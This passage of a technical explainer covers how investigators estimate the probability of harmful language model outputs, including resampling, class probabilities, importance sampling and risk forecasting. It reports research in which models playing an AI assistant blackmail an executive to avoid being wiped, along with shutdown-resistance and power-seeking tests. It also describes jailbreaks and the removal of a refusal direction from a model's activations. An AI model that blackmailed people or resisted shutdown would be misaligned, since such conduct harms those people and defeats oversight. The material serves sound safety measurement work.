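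Thirty samples at each position are plenty to detect a jump from 3 to 71 percent, but distinguishing 2 percent from 3 percent takes about 2,000. If the true share stays at 50 percent throughout a 300-token reply, 30 samples per position will probably produce an apparent jump of more than 30 points somewhere. The investigator should confirm any suspected fork with fresh samples on both sides of it.

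Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, tested how much of the apparent movement is noise. They used 100 multiple-choice exam questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, Llama 3 and a version of Llama trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. They sampled 200 continuations per branch for the main dataset and 1,000 for two questions, generating nearly two billion tokens in total. The noise fell in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$, as the formula predicts, so quadrupling the samples halves it. With enough samples, the curves were smooth except at a few sharp forks. GPT-3.5's outcome distributions, measured with 30 samples per branch, probably looked more erratic than they were.

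Because most of the curve is smooth, neighboring positions can share their samples. *Forking Fast* first looks for change points, then averages nearby results, but never across a change point. With 30 continuations per branch at every fourth token, this smoothing had about the same effect as taking 3.3 times as many samples.

Smoothing helps least at large forks, which are the ones an investigator most wants to find. The gain near forks disappeared for jumps of at least 15 percentage points, and the raw data were slightly better for jumps of at least 20 points. The method also underestimates its own error. On the questions used to develop it, its 90 percent intervals contained the true value only 48 to 64 percent of the time. The longest continuations were 1,536 tokens, much shorter than many agent runs. According to the paper, an AI agent called Silico carried out the research and wrote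 the first draft under human direction, so independent replication would be especially useful.

For a long log, searching in stages requires fewer samples. The investigator can sample continuations after each sentence or agent step, find the interval where the share of harmful continuations rises most, and repeatedly halve it by testing the midpoint until one token remains. An interval of 16 tokens takes four such tests. This search can miss a rise that reverses between two sampled points. *Forking Fast* also found that wider spacing made estimates less accurate near forks. With 30 continuations per branch, the average error there rose from 0.067 when sampling every fourth token to 0.159 when sampling every sixteenth, on a scale from 0 to 1.

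### Locating the turn in a blackmail scenario

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025; published at ICLR 2026) applied resampling to a harmful outcome. It adapted a test scenario from Anthropic in which the model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's email. The emails reveal that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. In some runs, the model threatens to expose the affair unless he cancels the wipe.

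The researchers collected 20 passages of reasoning that had ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models, then sampled 100 continuations at every sentence. Another language model sorted the continuations into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail. It also labeled the sentences by function, such as assessing the situation, identifying leverage, making a plan or expressing self-preservation.

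They worked with sentences rather than tokens because they wanted to know which ideas in the reasoning mattered. Replacing a sentence once proved uninformative. All the categories then seemed about equally important, partly because a model often writes the same idea again a little later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea was gone. After each attempt they looked for the closest match in the new text, and if it was similar enough they resampled from there. The number of attempts is the sentence's resilience. They then compared the outcomes of runs in which the idea never came back with the outcomes when the original sentence was present:

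$$\text{importance} = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{idea absent}) \;\big\|\; p(\text{outcome} \mid \text{sentence present})\,\big]$$

Self-preservation sentences, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had the lowest resilience, disappearing after about one to four attempts. Their importance, measured by KL divergence, was only about 0.001 to 0.003. If half of all outcomes were blackmail, a KL divergence of 0.002 would mean a change of about 3 percentage points in the blackmail rate. Planning sentences, such as one proposing an email that threatens to expose the affair, mattered more.

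The measure itself partly produces the result for planning sentences, because a run in which the model never again writes anything like "threaten to expose the affair" can hardly end in blackmail. Selecting runs this way would tend to exaggerate an idea's importance, so the very low value for self-preservation is more convincing.

Removing the idea of survival from the written reasoning hardly changed what the models did, although an investigator reading one of these logs would probably have taken the sentence about survival as the motive. Macar and colleagues call this a null finding and note that it doesn't settle whether self-preservation influences a model in ways that don't appear in its written reasoning. Most of their evidence also comes from a single scenario.

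### Why deleting or rewriting text is not the same

Resampling tests a suspicious sentence by replacing it with one the model could have written at that point. Deleting the sentence instead may leave text the model would never have written, and the model may restore the missing idea when it continues. If a handwritten replacement doesn't fit, the model may carry on as before, as though the replacement were a mistake.

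Macar and colleagues compared these approaches by inserting sentences that expressed doubt, ethical concern or another reason to stop. Some were handwritten or taken from other models or from a different run of the same model. For the resampled sentences, they generated many candidates at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. The handwritten and borrowed sentences mostly had little effect on the blackmail rate. The resampled ones had larger effects, in some cases reducing it to zero.

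The main advantage of resampling was in the final outcome, and the immediate effects differed less. In the blackmail runs, 11 percent of the resampled sentences had no visible effect on the text just after them, compared with 25 to 28 percent of the others. The model changed its plan after 67 percent of the resampled sentences and after 62 to 65 percent of the others.

Resampling is harder for an agent, because a continuation may call tools. The investigator has to restore the files, web pages and other surroundings as they were at that moment, let each continuation act on its own copy, and make sure that none of them can cause the harm again. The runs also soon diverge, so the investigator can still compare their final outcomes but not their individual steps. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action that a web-browsing agent had chosen.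 One step later, the original and altered runs picked the same action only 28 percent of the time, and the pages they reached had a word overlap of 0.52, where 1 means identical.

### When no single token is to blame

The harmful share can also rise gradually. Suppose it is 2, 5, 11, 22, 38, 57, 76, 90 and 98 percent after successive sentences of an agent's reasoning. It first passes one half between 38 and 57, and it grows by the largest factor between 2 and 5. The largest rise is 19 percentage points, which occurs both from 38 to 57 and from 57 to 76. These rules don't all select the same sentence, and none of them identifies one that turned a safe run into a harmful one.

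A surprisal profile helps little here. By the same inequality, the whole passage must have at least 3.9 nats of surprisal, but no single sentence needs more than 0.92. That is too little to notice in a 300-token reply with a typical total of 150 nats.

Macar and colleagues found gradual changes of this kind when they studied hints. They gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model exam questions with a remark such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", where B was wrong. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the wrong answer it suggested. For each question, they picked one passage of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint. They cut the reasoning after each sentence, attached the part before the cut to the same question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations.

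The share of hinted answers usually rose steadily as the researchers kept more of the reasoning, and no single sentence accounted for most of the increase. Each sentence was plausible enough that the model didn't immediately reject it, even without the hint. Hinted reasoning also contained the word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, 30 percent less often. The researchers call this "nudged reasoning". The evidence comes from one fairly small model and hand-picked examples, but it is a good reason not to assume that every harmful run has a single point where the harmful outcome became likely.

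An investigator can use the same technique on an incident. Suppose the system prompt contained the line "Avoid bothering staff with questions". The investigator removes the line, keeps the logged reasoning up to a certain sentence, and samples continuations. If most of them still delete the backup, the reasoning up to that point is enough to lead to the deletion without the instruction. If the share falls sharply, the model still depended on the instruction in its context. Repeating the test after each sentence shows how the influence builds up, and the investigator can then report the instruction and the whole stretch of reasoning instead of blaming one word.

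## How likely was harm of the same kind in any wording?

The score covers only the logged sentence, "Delete the backup now". The administrator would have lost the same data if the assistant had written "You can remove that backup". To find out how likely the harm was, an investigator needs the class probability, which is the probability in a given context that the model produces any output of a defined harmful kind, whatever its wording.

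### A sum over every harmful output

Let $J(y)$ be 1 if a judge calls the output $y$ harmful and 0 if not. The judge can be a person, a program that looks for certain words, or another language model with written instructions. The class probability is

$$P_{\text{harm}}(c) = \sum_{y \,:\, J(y)=1} p(y \mid c)$$

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) defines it this way for outputs up to a fixed length. The sum covers every harmful token sequence, including alternative tokenizations of the same text. For estimating recurrence, $p$ is again the sampling distribution.

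The logged output's probability is one term of this sum, and no term is negative, so it is a lower bound on the class probability. The bound can be informative for a short reply. The model writes exactly "Delete the backup now" about once in 195 tries, so it gives harmful advice at least that often.

For a long reply, the bound is nearly useless. Even the probabilities of a million harmful 300-token wordings, at the typical $10^{-65}$ each, would add up to only $10^{-59}$. Yet the class probability could be one in a thousand, or nearly 1, because any share of the roughly $10^{65}$ typical replies may be harmful. There are too many terms to add up, so every practical method either estimates the sum or finds a better lower bound.

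### Counting harmful samples

The simplest estimate is the share of harmful replies among $n$ fresh samples, which requires no assumptions about which wordings are likely. If the probability of a harmful reply is $p$, the standard error relative to $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, so a relative error of 10 percent takes about 100 harmful samples. This agrees with Cooper and colleagues, who say that reliably estimating a probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples.

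Often none of the samples is harmful. The chance of that is $(1-p)^n$, and setting it equal to 5 percent gives the highest class probability that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

| Samples, none harmful | Upper limit on the class probability (95% confidence) | Harmful replies per million at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
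| 100 | 3.0% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.030% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

A run of 1,000 harmless replies is compatible with a class probability of up to about 0.3 percent. (A two-sided 95 percent interval has a slightly higher upper end, 0.37 percent.) The investigator chose this context because it produced the logged output, so they shouldn't count that output as a hit. It shows only that the probability is above zero.

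*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) shows how much a small sample can miss. Angell, Singhal and colleagues took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a standard test set, and added no jailbreaks (wording designed to get around a model's safety training). They compared a single greedy reply to each request with 10,000 replies sampled at temperature 1. A language model trained for the purpose judged the replies.

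| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of these hits may be the judge's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would have a flagged reply even if the model never produced anything harmful. The result for Olmo-3-7B suggests a lower error rate. If the judge's mistakes were spread evenly over the requests, it wrongly flagged at most about one in 50,000 of that model's replies. A similar error rate would explain only a small part of the results for the two Llama models and Qwen.

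Even 10,000 samples leave a wide margin of error. Angell and colleagues note that ten harmful replies in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.001, with a 95 percent interval that starts at 0.00048. They print the upper end as 0.00018, which is below the lower end and must be a misprint for 0.0018.

### Near matches to the logged text

When the investigator has a particular text in mind, adding the probabilities of its close variants to its own gives a tighter lower bound. For the *Gatsby* passage from the first section, including the two near matches raises the total from 0.1431 to at least 0.3579.

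There are far too many near matches to score them all. For a 50-token text and a vocabulary of 32,000, replacing up to two tokens already gives more than $10^{12}$ variants. Cooper and colleagues therefore search for the probable ones with a modified form of beam search:

1. Start from the context and extend it by each of the 40 most probable tokens.
2. Keep the 20 most probable partial texts and discard the rest.
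3. Extend each of those by its own 40 most probable tokens, and repeat until the texts reach the required length.
4. At the last step, keep all of the candidates, up to 800.
5. Add up the probabilities of those that differ from the target by at most five token insertions, deletions or replacements.

The search calculates the probability of every candidate exactly under the decoding settings, so the total is always a lower bound. For the *Gatsby* passage, the bound was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text. For another passage, with Llama 2 7B, it was about 0.01, or 89 percent of an estimate from 10,000 samples. The search took about as much compute as generating 20 samples.

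Exact matching can miss the risk altogether. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 *Gatsby* passages reached the researchers' threshold of 0.001 only when near matches were counted, and 1,289 of these had an exact-text probability of zero under top-k sampling. In one case, a near match that differed only in the spacing around a dash brought the total probability to 0.777. As a check, the researchers ran the method on Wikipedia text written after another model's training, and it found almost nothing.

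These results come from memorized text, which the method depends on. A 50-token text with a probability of at least 0.001 can differ from the model's most probable token at no more than nine positions, so step 2 is likely to keep its near matches. An ordinary 50-token reply at 0.5 nats per token has a probability of about $10^{-11}$, and 800 equally probable variants would total only about $10^{-8}$. The search is therefore better suited to short, predictable outputs, such as the command an agent writes after deciding to delete a file.

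Counting edits is also a poor test of harm. "Keep the backup now" is safe advice, though it differs from "Delete the backup now" by only one token. "You can remove that backup" is as harmful as the "Delete" sentence but shares only the word "backup" with it. The basic version of the search doesn't use the edit distance until step 5, so an investigator can use a judge of harm there instead. The total is then a lower bound on the class probability itself.

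### Trees of likely continuations

Kapoor and colleagues build a tree of likely continuations and have a judge label the end of every branch. At each point they keep the most probable next tokens until their combined probability reaches a limit $\alpha$, but never more than $k$ tokens, and they stop after $L$ tokens. The probability of harm is the total probability of the branches that the judge labels harmful. They don't rescale the probabilities of the tokens they keep, so the probability they discard counts as unknown.

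If the limit of $k$ tokens never applies, the branches together have a probability of at least $\alpha^L$. In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.99, $k$ was 2 and $L$ was 8, which would guarantee a total of at least 92 percent. But with only two tokens allowed at each step, the limit often applies and the guarantee no longer holds. In the backup example, "Keep" and "Check" have a combined probability of 0.98, which is less than 0.99. The tree can't add a third token, so it leaves out "Delete" and therefore the logged reply.

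Kapoor and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 100 harmful requests. None of the greedy replies was harmful, but the harmful probabilities in the trees differed by a factor of about 100:

| Model | Harmful greedy replies | Harmful probability, plain request | Harmful probability, worst of 18 jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 0% | 0.211 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 | 0.907 |
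| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0% | 0.004 | 0.906 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 0.002 | 0.144 |

Eight tokens are enough for "Sure, here is how you can", but seldom for actual instructions. The judge therefore mostly detects whether a reply has begun to comply, and some replies that begin that way turn out to be harmless or useless.

Kapoor and colleagues tested whether the tree's figures predict real replies. For each model, they sampled 100 full replies to each of 540 combinations of request and jailbreak, and scored them with a different judge. The rank correlation between the rate of harmful replies and the tree's figures was between 0.53 and 0.73. For each request, the jailbreak that the tree ranked highest produced harmful replies 2.6 to 7.4 times as often as one chosen at random. The tree can therefore help decide which contexts to examine first, but this test doesn't show that a figure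 of 0.2 means harm in 20 percent of replies.

### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

For very rare harms, plain sampling gives only an upper limit on the probability. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that the estimate is almost always zero whether the true probability is $10^{-10}$ or $10^{-20}$. They compared several alternatives on very small models, and importance sampling did best. However, they measured how often random inputs make a given token the model's first choice, whereas an incident investigator has one fixed context and random outputs.

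Angell and colleagues apply importance sampling, which Geh and colleagues used for tokenizations, to the investigator's problem. They draw the replies from an unsafe version of the model, which produces harmful ones often. If $p$ is the original model and $q$ the unsafe version, the estimate from $N$ replies is

$$\hat{P}_{\text{harm}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(y_i)\,\frac{p(y_i \mid c)}{q(y_i \mid c)}, \qquad y_i \text{ sampled from } q$$

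Each weight is the exponential of the difference between two scores, so the calculation uses teacher forcing on both models.

Suppose a reply about the backup is harmful exactly when it begins with "Delete". The original model writes that token with probability 0.02 and the unsafe version with probability 0.5, and both continue in the same way. Each harmful reply from the unsafe version then has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04. About 50 of 100 replies from the unsafe version will be harmful, so the estimate will be about 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, the original model's true probability of harm, with a standard error of 0.002. If the 100 replies came from the original model instead, only about two would be harmful, and the standard error would be 0.014.

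In general the variance of the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{y} J(y)\,\frac{p(y \mid c)^2}{q(y \mid c)} - P_{\text{harm}}(c)^2\right)$$

The error in the estimate is large if the unsafe version rarely produces some kind of harmful reply that the original model produces more often. If the unsafe version never produces that kind, the estimate is too low however many samples the investigator takes. If it produces that kind very rarely, the estimate will usually be too low, and the investigator can't tell this from the samples. Suppose that the original model deletes backups mainly after reasoning that they are obsolete, while the unsafe version deletes them on request without that reasoning. Most samples would then lack the reasoning that usually precedes the original model's deletions.

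Long replies make the weights unstable because small differences between the two models at each token add up. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 0.2 nats per token and the tokens are independent, its standard deviation over 300 tokens is 3.5 nats, enough to change a weight by a factor of about 30. A few replies then dominate the estimate.

Angell and colleagues limit this by keeping the unsafe version close to the original. To make the unsafe version, they find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates harmful requests from harmless ones and partly remove it, which makes refusals less likely. They can also mix the two models' probabilities at each token, or use the unsafe version to generate only the opening and the original to generate the rest. After the switch, the sampling probabilities match the original model's, so only the opening affects the weight.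 They chose the settings automatically using a tenth of the requests.

The method matched estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, with 500 being enough for probabilities around $10^{-4}$. It also worked for two milder faults, flattery and invented facts, and saved more samples when the fault was rarer. But the comparison excluded requests for which the 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply. It therefore does not confirm the reported probabilities that are far smaller than $10^{-4}$, including one of $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4.

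A class probability also applies to only one context. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective at eliciting harm. For one request, the probability of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about $10^{-7}$ to 0.28 under the worst rephrasing. The highest of 25 estimates tends to be too high, so the researchers checked 100 of the requests by sampling 100 replies to each version. At least one reply was harmful for 11 percent of the original requests and 61 percent of the worst rephrasings. An investigator who retypes the user's question from memory could therefore get an estimate that is wrong by several orders of magnitude.

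Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version, but they extrapolate instead of weighting. They mix the logits of the two models,

$$\text{logits}(\alpha) = \alpha \,\text{logits}_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\,\text{logits}_{\text{unsafe}}$$

and measure how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at several values of $\alpha$. Below a compliance rate of 50 percent, the logarithm of the rate fell roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ increased, so they extended the line to $\alpha = 1$, the original model. For instance, rates of 10, 1 and 0.1 percent at $\alpha$ = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 would give an estimate of 0.01 percent.

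Pernice and Aranguri tested this on Qwen 3 4B with harmful requests that it had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which requests the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method did as well as plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than importance sampling. However, the importance sampling in this comparison drew from the fully altered model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues found important. The test also measured how well the method ranks requests, which doesn't require accurate probabilities. Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line in one small model, and they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

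The best method for an incident depends on how rare the harm is and what access the investigator has:

| Method | When to use it | Access needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | First, in every case | Ability to run the model | The restored context is right |
| Beam search | Short, predictable outputs | Token probabilities | A few wordings have most of the probability |
| Bounded tree | Choosing which contexts to examine | Token probabilities | The opening reveals whether the reply will be harmful |
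| Importance sampling | Harm too rare for plain sampling | Weights | The unsafe version causes harm in the same ways |
| Extrapolation | The same, as a cross-check | Token probabilities of both versions | The trend continues to the original model |

### From one context to many requests

A harm that is rare in every single context can still be likely somewhere among many. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, studied this for requests about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They had a model write 100,000 requests on each of 19 topics and removed any that already contained the answer. For each request they wanted the probability of a harmful reply, which they call the elicitation probability and which is the class probability for that request. They measured it in three ways:

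| Measure | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of one fixed sentence that contains the harmful information | One forward pass | Every other wording |
| Probability of the key word in that sentence, given the request and the words before it | One forward pass | How unlikely the model was to write those earlier words |
| Share of sampled replies that contain the key word anywhere | 100 to 500 samples per request | Harm too rare for that number of samples |

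In the backup example, the first two measures differ widely. The fixed sentence "Delete the backup now" has a probability of 0.005, but " backup" after "Delete the" has a probability of 0.9. The second figure is relevant only if someone can supply the first two words of the reply, as some interfaces allow. The third measure is closest to the class probability, but it works only with a key word that harmless replies don't contain. "Backup" would not work, because the harmless reply "Keep the backup" also contains it.

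If the model gives one reply to each of $n$ requests with harmful probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$, the probability of at least one harmful reply is

$$R = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk. With 10,000 requests that each have a probability of 0.0001, it is 63 percent, although no single request is likely to succeed. If instead 9,999 requests each have a probability of one in a million and the last has a probability of 0.5, the aggregate risk is about 50 percent, nearly all of it from the last request. The formula assumes that the replies are independent given the requests, so it would not apply to the Hugging Face agents.

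The riskiest requests may be too rare to appear in a test set, so Jones and colleagues extrapolate from the ones that do. Let $Q(n)$ be the harmful probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds. They fit

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-s}$$

to the ten riskiest requests in the test set, where $C$ and $s$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in $n$ thus multiplies the surprisal of a harmful reply by the same factor. If the surprisal is 20 nats for the riskiest request in 100 and 14 nats for the riskiest in 1,000, the factor is 0.7, and the formula predicts 9.8 nats for 10,000 and 6.9 nats for 100,000. The corresponding probability rises from $2 \times 10^{-9}$ to 0.001.

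They compared these forecasts with the measured values and with a simpler forecast, which fits a log-normal curve to the surprisals of all the requests. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 is a factor of 10:

| Quantity | Measure | Average error | Average error of the simpler forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest harmful probability | Fixed sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a threshold | Key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
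| Aggregate risk | Fixed sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |

Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, reports that 86 percent of forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of 10 of the true risk. Across all settings, Jones and colleagues report 72 percent for forecasts of the highest harmful probability. If that share and the average error of 1.7 powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28 percent were wrong by more than three powers of ten on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

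A smaller experiment used the third measure on 10,000 requests to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The average error in the highest harmful probability was only 0.17 powers of ten, partly because the probabilities were much larger. (The paper gives the absolute error as 0.172 in one place and 0.12 in another.) When no request in the test set had a probability above 0.5 but a later one did, the forecast predicted that one would 75 percent of the time. The researchers also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler forecast.

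The forecasts assume that future requests resemble the test set, which won't hold if attackers adapt to the model. They also cover at most 1,000 times as many requests as the test set, far fewer than the billions that a popular model receives. An investigator studying an incident can use the aggregate formula without extrapolating. If the investigator can collect the contexts in which other users asked about a full disk, the formula combines the class probability for each context into the chance that at least one of those users received the same advice.

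### Who decides what is harmful?

Every class probability depends on the judge and on where the investigator draws the boundary of the class. In the backup case, 1,000 fresh replies might give these invented counts:

| Definition of harm | Harmful replies | Estimated class probability |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to delete the backup, with no caution | 14 | 1.4% |
| Tells the user to delete it, with or without a caution | 38 | 3.8% |
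| Any advice that would lose data if followed | 61 | 6.1% |

All three estimates are correct for their definitions, and a wider class is always at least as probable as a narrower class it contains. Someone who has seen the counts could choose a definition to suit their side, since a developer would prefer the first row and a claimant the third. The investigator should therefore write down the definition before sampling and also report estimates for a narrower and a wider one.

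The judge's mistakes are a separate problem, and they grow more serious as the harm gets rarer. If the judge catches a share $s$ of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless ones, the share it flags is

$$m = s\,P_{\text{harm}} + f\,(1 - P_{\text{harm}})$$

If the true class probability is 0.1 percent, $s$ = 0.9 and $f$ = 0.002, the judge flags 0.29 percent of replies, and about two-thirds of those are harmless. Solving for $P_{\text{harm}}$ corrects for this only if $s$ and $f$ are known accurately, which they rarely are. Reading every flagged reply is safer, and there are few to read when the harm is rare. To check for missed harms, the investigator can read a random sample of unflagged replies. If all 300 replies in a sample are harmless, then by the zero-hit formula at most about 1 percent of unflagged replies are harmful, which is too loose a limit for a very rare harm.

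Importance sampling is especially sensitive to false alarms. The unsafe version refuses less often than the original, so a refusal tends to have a weight above 1, while a harmful reply may have a weight of 0.0002. If the judge mistakes one such refusal for harm, it would add at least 0.002 to an estimate from 500 samples, which is 20 times a true probability of $10^{-4}$. The investigator should read the flagged replies with the largest weights first.

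The studies' checks address this objection only partly. Angell and colleagues used the same judge for their estimates and for the 10,000 ordinary samples, so the agreement confirms the sampling method but not the judge. Kapoor and colleagues used a second judge, and the ranking largely held up, but they state that their probabilities depend on the judge models. Jones and colleagues checked for key words instead of using a language-model judge, which makes the result repeatable but less closely tied to harm. None of these studies covers long agent runs, where the judge would have to decide whether a series of commands caused damage. This decision is easier for an incident like the backup deletion, because the investigator can check in a copy of the system whether the backup still exists.

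## What does the score show about the model's propensity to cause harm?

A class probability covers every wording of a harm, but only in one context. A model's propensity is how readily it produces that kind of harm across all the contexts it meets in use. The simplest way to turn this into a number is to average the class probability over those contexts:

$$\text{propensity} = \sum_{c} D(c)\,P_{\text{harm}}(c)$$

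Here $D(c)$ is the share of conversations that have context $c$. The score of a logged output is the probability of one wording in one context, so it is only one term of one of these class probabilities. The score alone therefore can't prove that the output was an accident, even if it is very low, or that the model is dangerous, even if it is very high.

### Does a low score mean the harm was a fluke?

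The probability of a harmful output is the probability that the model does harm at all, times the probability that it does so in exactly these words:

$$\log p(y \mid c) = \log P_{\text{harm}}(c) + \log p(y \mid c, \text{harm})$$

Suppose a harmful 300-token message has a score of −150. If the class probability is 0.9, the first term is −0.1 and the wording accounts for the other −149.9. If the class probability is one in a million, the first term is −13.8 and the wording accounts for the other −136.2. Scores of ordinary 300-token replies can easily differ by 15 nats, so the investigator can't tell from the total whether the harm was very likely or extremely rare.

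*Express Your Doubts* (2025) makes the same point about events in general. "The coin landed on Heads" and "Heads" describe the same event, but a model's probabilities for the two strings reflect how people express it rather than how often coins land on heads.

A text can also score badly just because the model would normally phrase it differently. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) tested whether models understand subtle differences in meaning, either by comparing the probabilities of two sentences or by asking the model to choose between them. Asking worked much better for the larger Gemma 4 models. The probability method also lost proportionally more accuracy when the sentences were further from the models' usual style. The study is about semantics, not harm, but an incident log can easily contain unusual phrasing, for instance if the model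 was imitating a user.

A low score is good evidence that a harm is rare when the harm has few possible wordings. If an agent can delete a backup only by calling one tool with one fixed argument, the probability of that call is close to the total probability of deleting the backup at that step. A value of one in 100,000 would then mean that the model, continuing from the same preceding text, would delete the backup about once in 100,000 attempts. This value doesn't measure how likely the model was to write the preceding text, which may have been unusual or may have been what it nearly always writes.

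### Does a high score mean the model is dangerous?

A high score is almost no evidence of what the model would advise in other contexts if the prompt largely determined the reply. For example, if a user asks the assistant to repeat "Delete the backup now", a high score for that reply is almost no evidence of what the model would advise an administrator with a full disk.

A high score can also come from a context that hardly ever occurs. The following numbers are invented:

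| Context | Share of conversations | Class probability | Cases in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long, elaborate jailbreak | 1 in 50 million | 0.9 | about 2 |
| An ordinary question about a full disk | 2% | 0.001 | 2,000 |

The ordinary question contributes over a thousand times as much to the model's propensity to cause harm, even though any one reply to it is very unlikely to be harmful.

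*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, describes a related problem with experiments that find models resisting shutdown. Researchers usually design these experiments to bring out the behavior, so a high rate of resistance could mean either that the model has a general tendency to preserve itself or that it is so easy to manipulate that a suitably crafted context could lead it to do almost anything. An investigator has the same difficulty when a determined user has spent hours steering a model towards a harmful reply.

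But a high score is a lower bound on the probability that the model produces any output in the same harmful class in that context. If the context is ordinary and doesn't dictate the answer, the developer has a serious problem.

### The log was chosen because it was harmful

The investigator examined the log only because the reply was harmful. This selection doesn't change the score, which is calculated on a fixed text, but it limits what the investigator can infer from finding a harmful reply.

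Suppose a model has 100 million conversations and the same class probability in each:

| Class probability | Expected harmful outputs | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | practically certain |

At a propensity of one in ten million, the model is safe in almost every conversation but still produces about ten incidents. At least one incident is equally likely in the last two rows, so finding one doesn't show which row applies, even though the propensities differ by a factor of 10,000. An investigator can tell the two rows apart by the number of reported incidents if they know roughly what share of incidents gets reported.

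Selection also affects which context the investigator sees. By Bayes' rule, the share of harmful logs that come from context $c$ is

$$P(c \mid \text{harm}) = \frac{D(c)\,P_{\text{harm}}(c)}{\sum_{c'} D(c')\,P_{\text{harm}}(c')}$$

so risky contexts are overrepresented. For example, let 99 million of the conversations have a class probability of one in 100 million, and the other million a class probability of one in 100,000. The first group produces about one harmful output and the second about ten. A randomly chosen harmful log therefore has a 91 percent chance of coming from the risky 1 percent of conversations. An investigator who carefully measures the class probability in that log's context will get a value about 90 times the model's average.

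Järviniemi and colleagues encountered a version of this when designing tests. Their first test environments typically produced no misbehavior, so they modified them until some appeared. They warn against "circular analysis." Suppose researchers adjust a scenario that includes a threat to the model until the model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misbehavior. The drop may have nothing to do with the threat, because the researchers selected that exact scenario for its high rate of misbehavior, and almost any change would probably lower that rate. This effect is called regression to the mean. To reduce the problem, Järviniemi and colleagues tried their modifications on randomly chosen versions of each scenario and on randomly chosen models.

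An incident context has been selected in a similar way, because it is the one conversation among millions that went wrong. Even an irrelevant edit might therefore lower the harmful share. If the share falls after the investigator deletes a suspicious instruction, they should check whether it also falls after they delete an irrelevant line of similar length.

### What a score can establish

A score can show that the recorded model could have produced the text under the recorded settings. This is informative only if the operator used truncation, because without it the model could have produced any text. Even with truncation, the score doesn't prove that the model wrote the text.

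Scores are much more informative when the investigator compares two for the same text. The length, wording and tokenization are identical, so any difference comes from whatever the investigator changed.

### Comparing two contexts

Suppose a logged harmful reply has a score of −140 with a disputed system-prompt instruction and −155 without it. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{p(y \mid c_{\text{with}})}{p(y \mid c_{\text{without}})} = e^{-140-(-155)} = e^{15} \approx 3.3 \text{ million}$$

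The model was 3.3 million times as likely to write this exact reply with the instruction as without it. That is far more than numerical noise would normally produce.

If the parties disagree about whether the instruction was in the prompt, the difference between the scores with and without it is strong evidence that it was. Someone who started with odds of 1,000 to 1 against would have to move to about 3,300 to 1 in favor. This calculation assumes that the rest of the context is right and that these are the only two possibilities, but another missing message might explain the reply even better.

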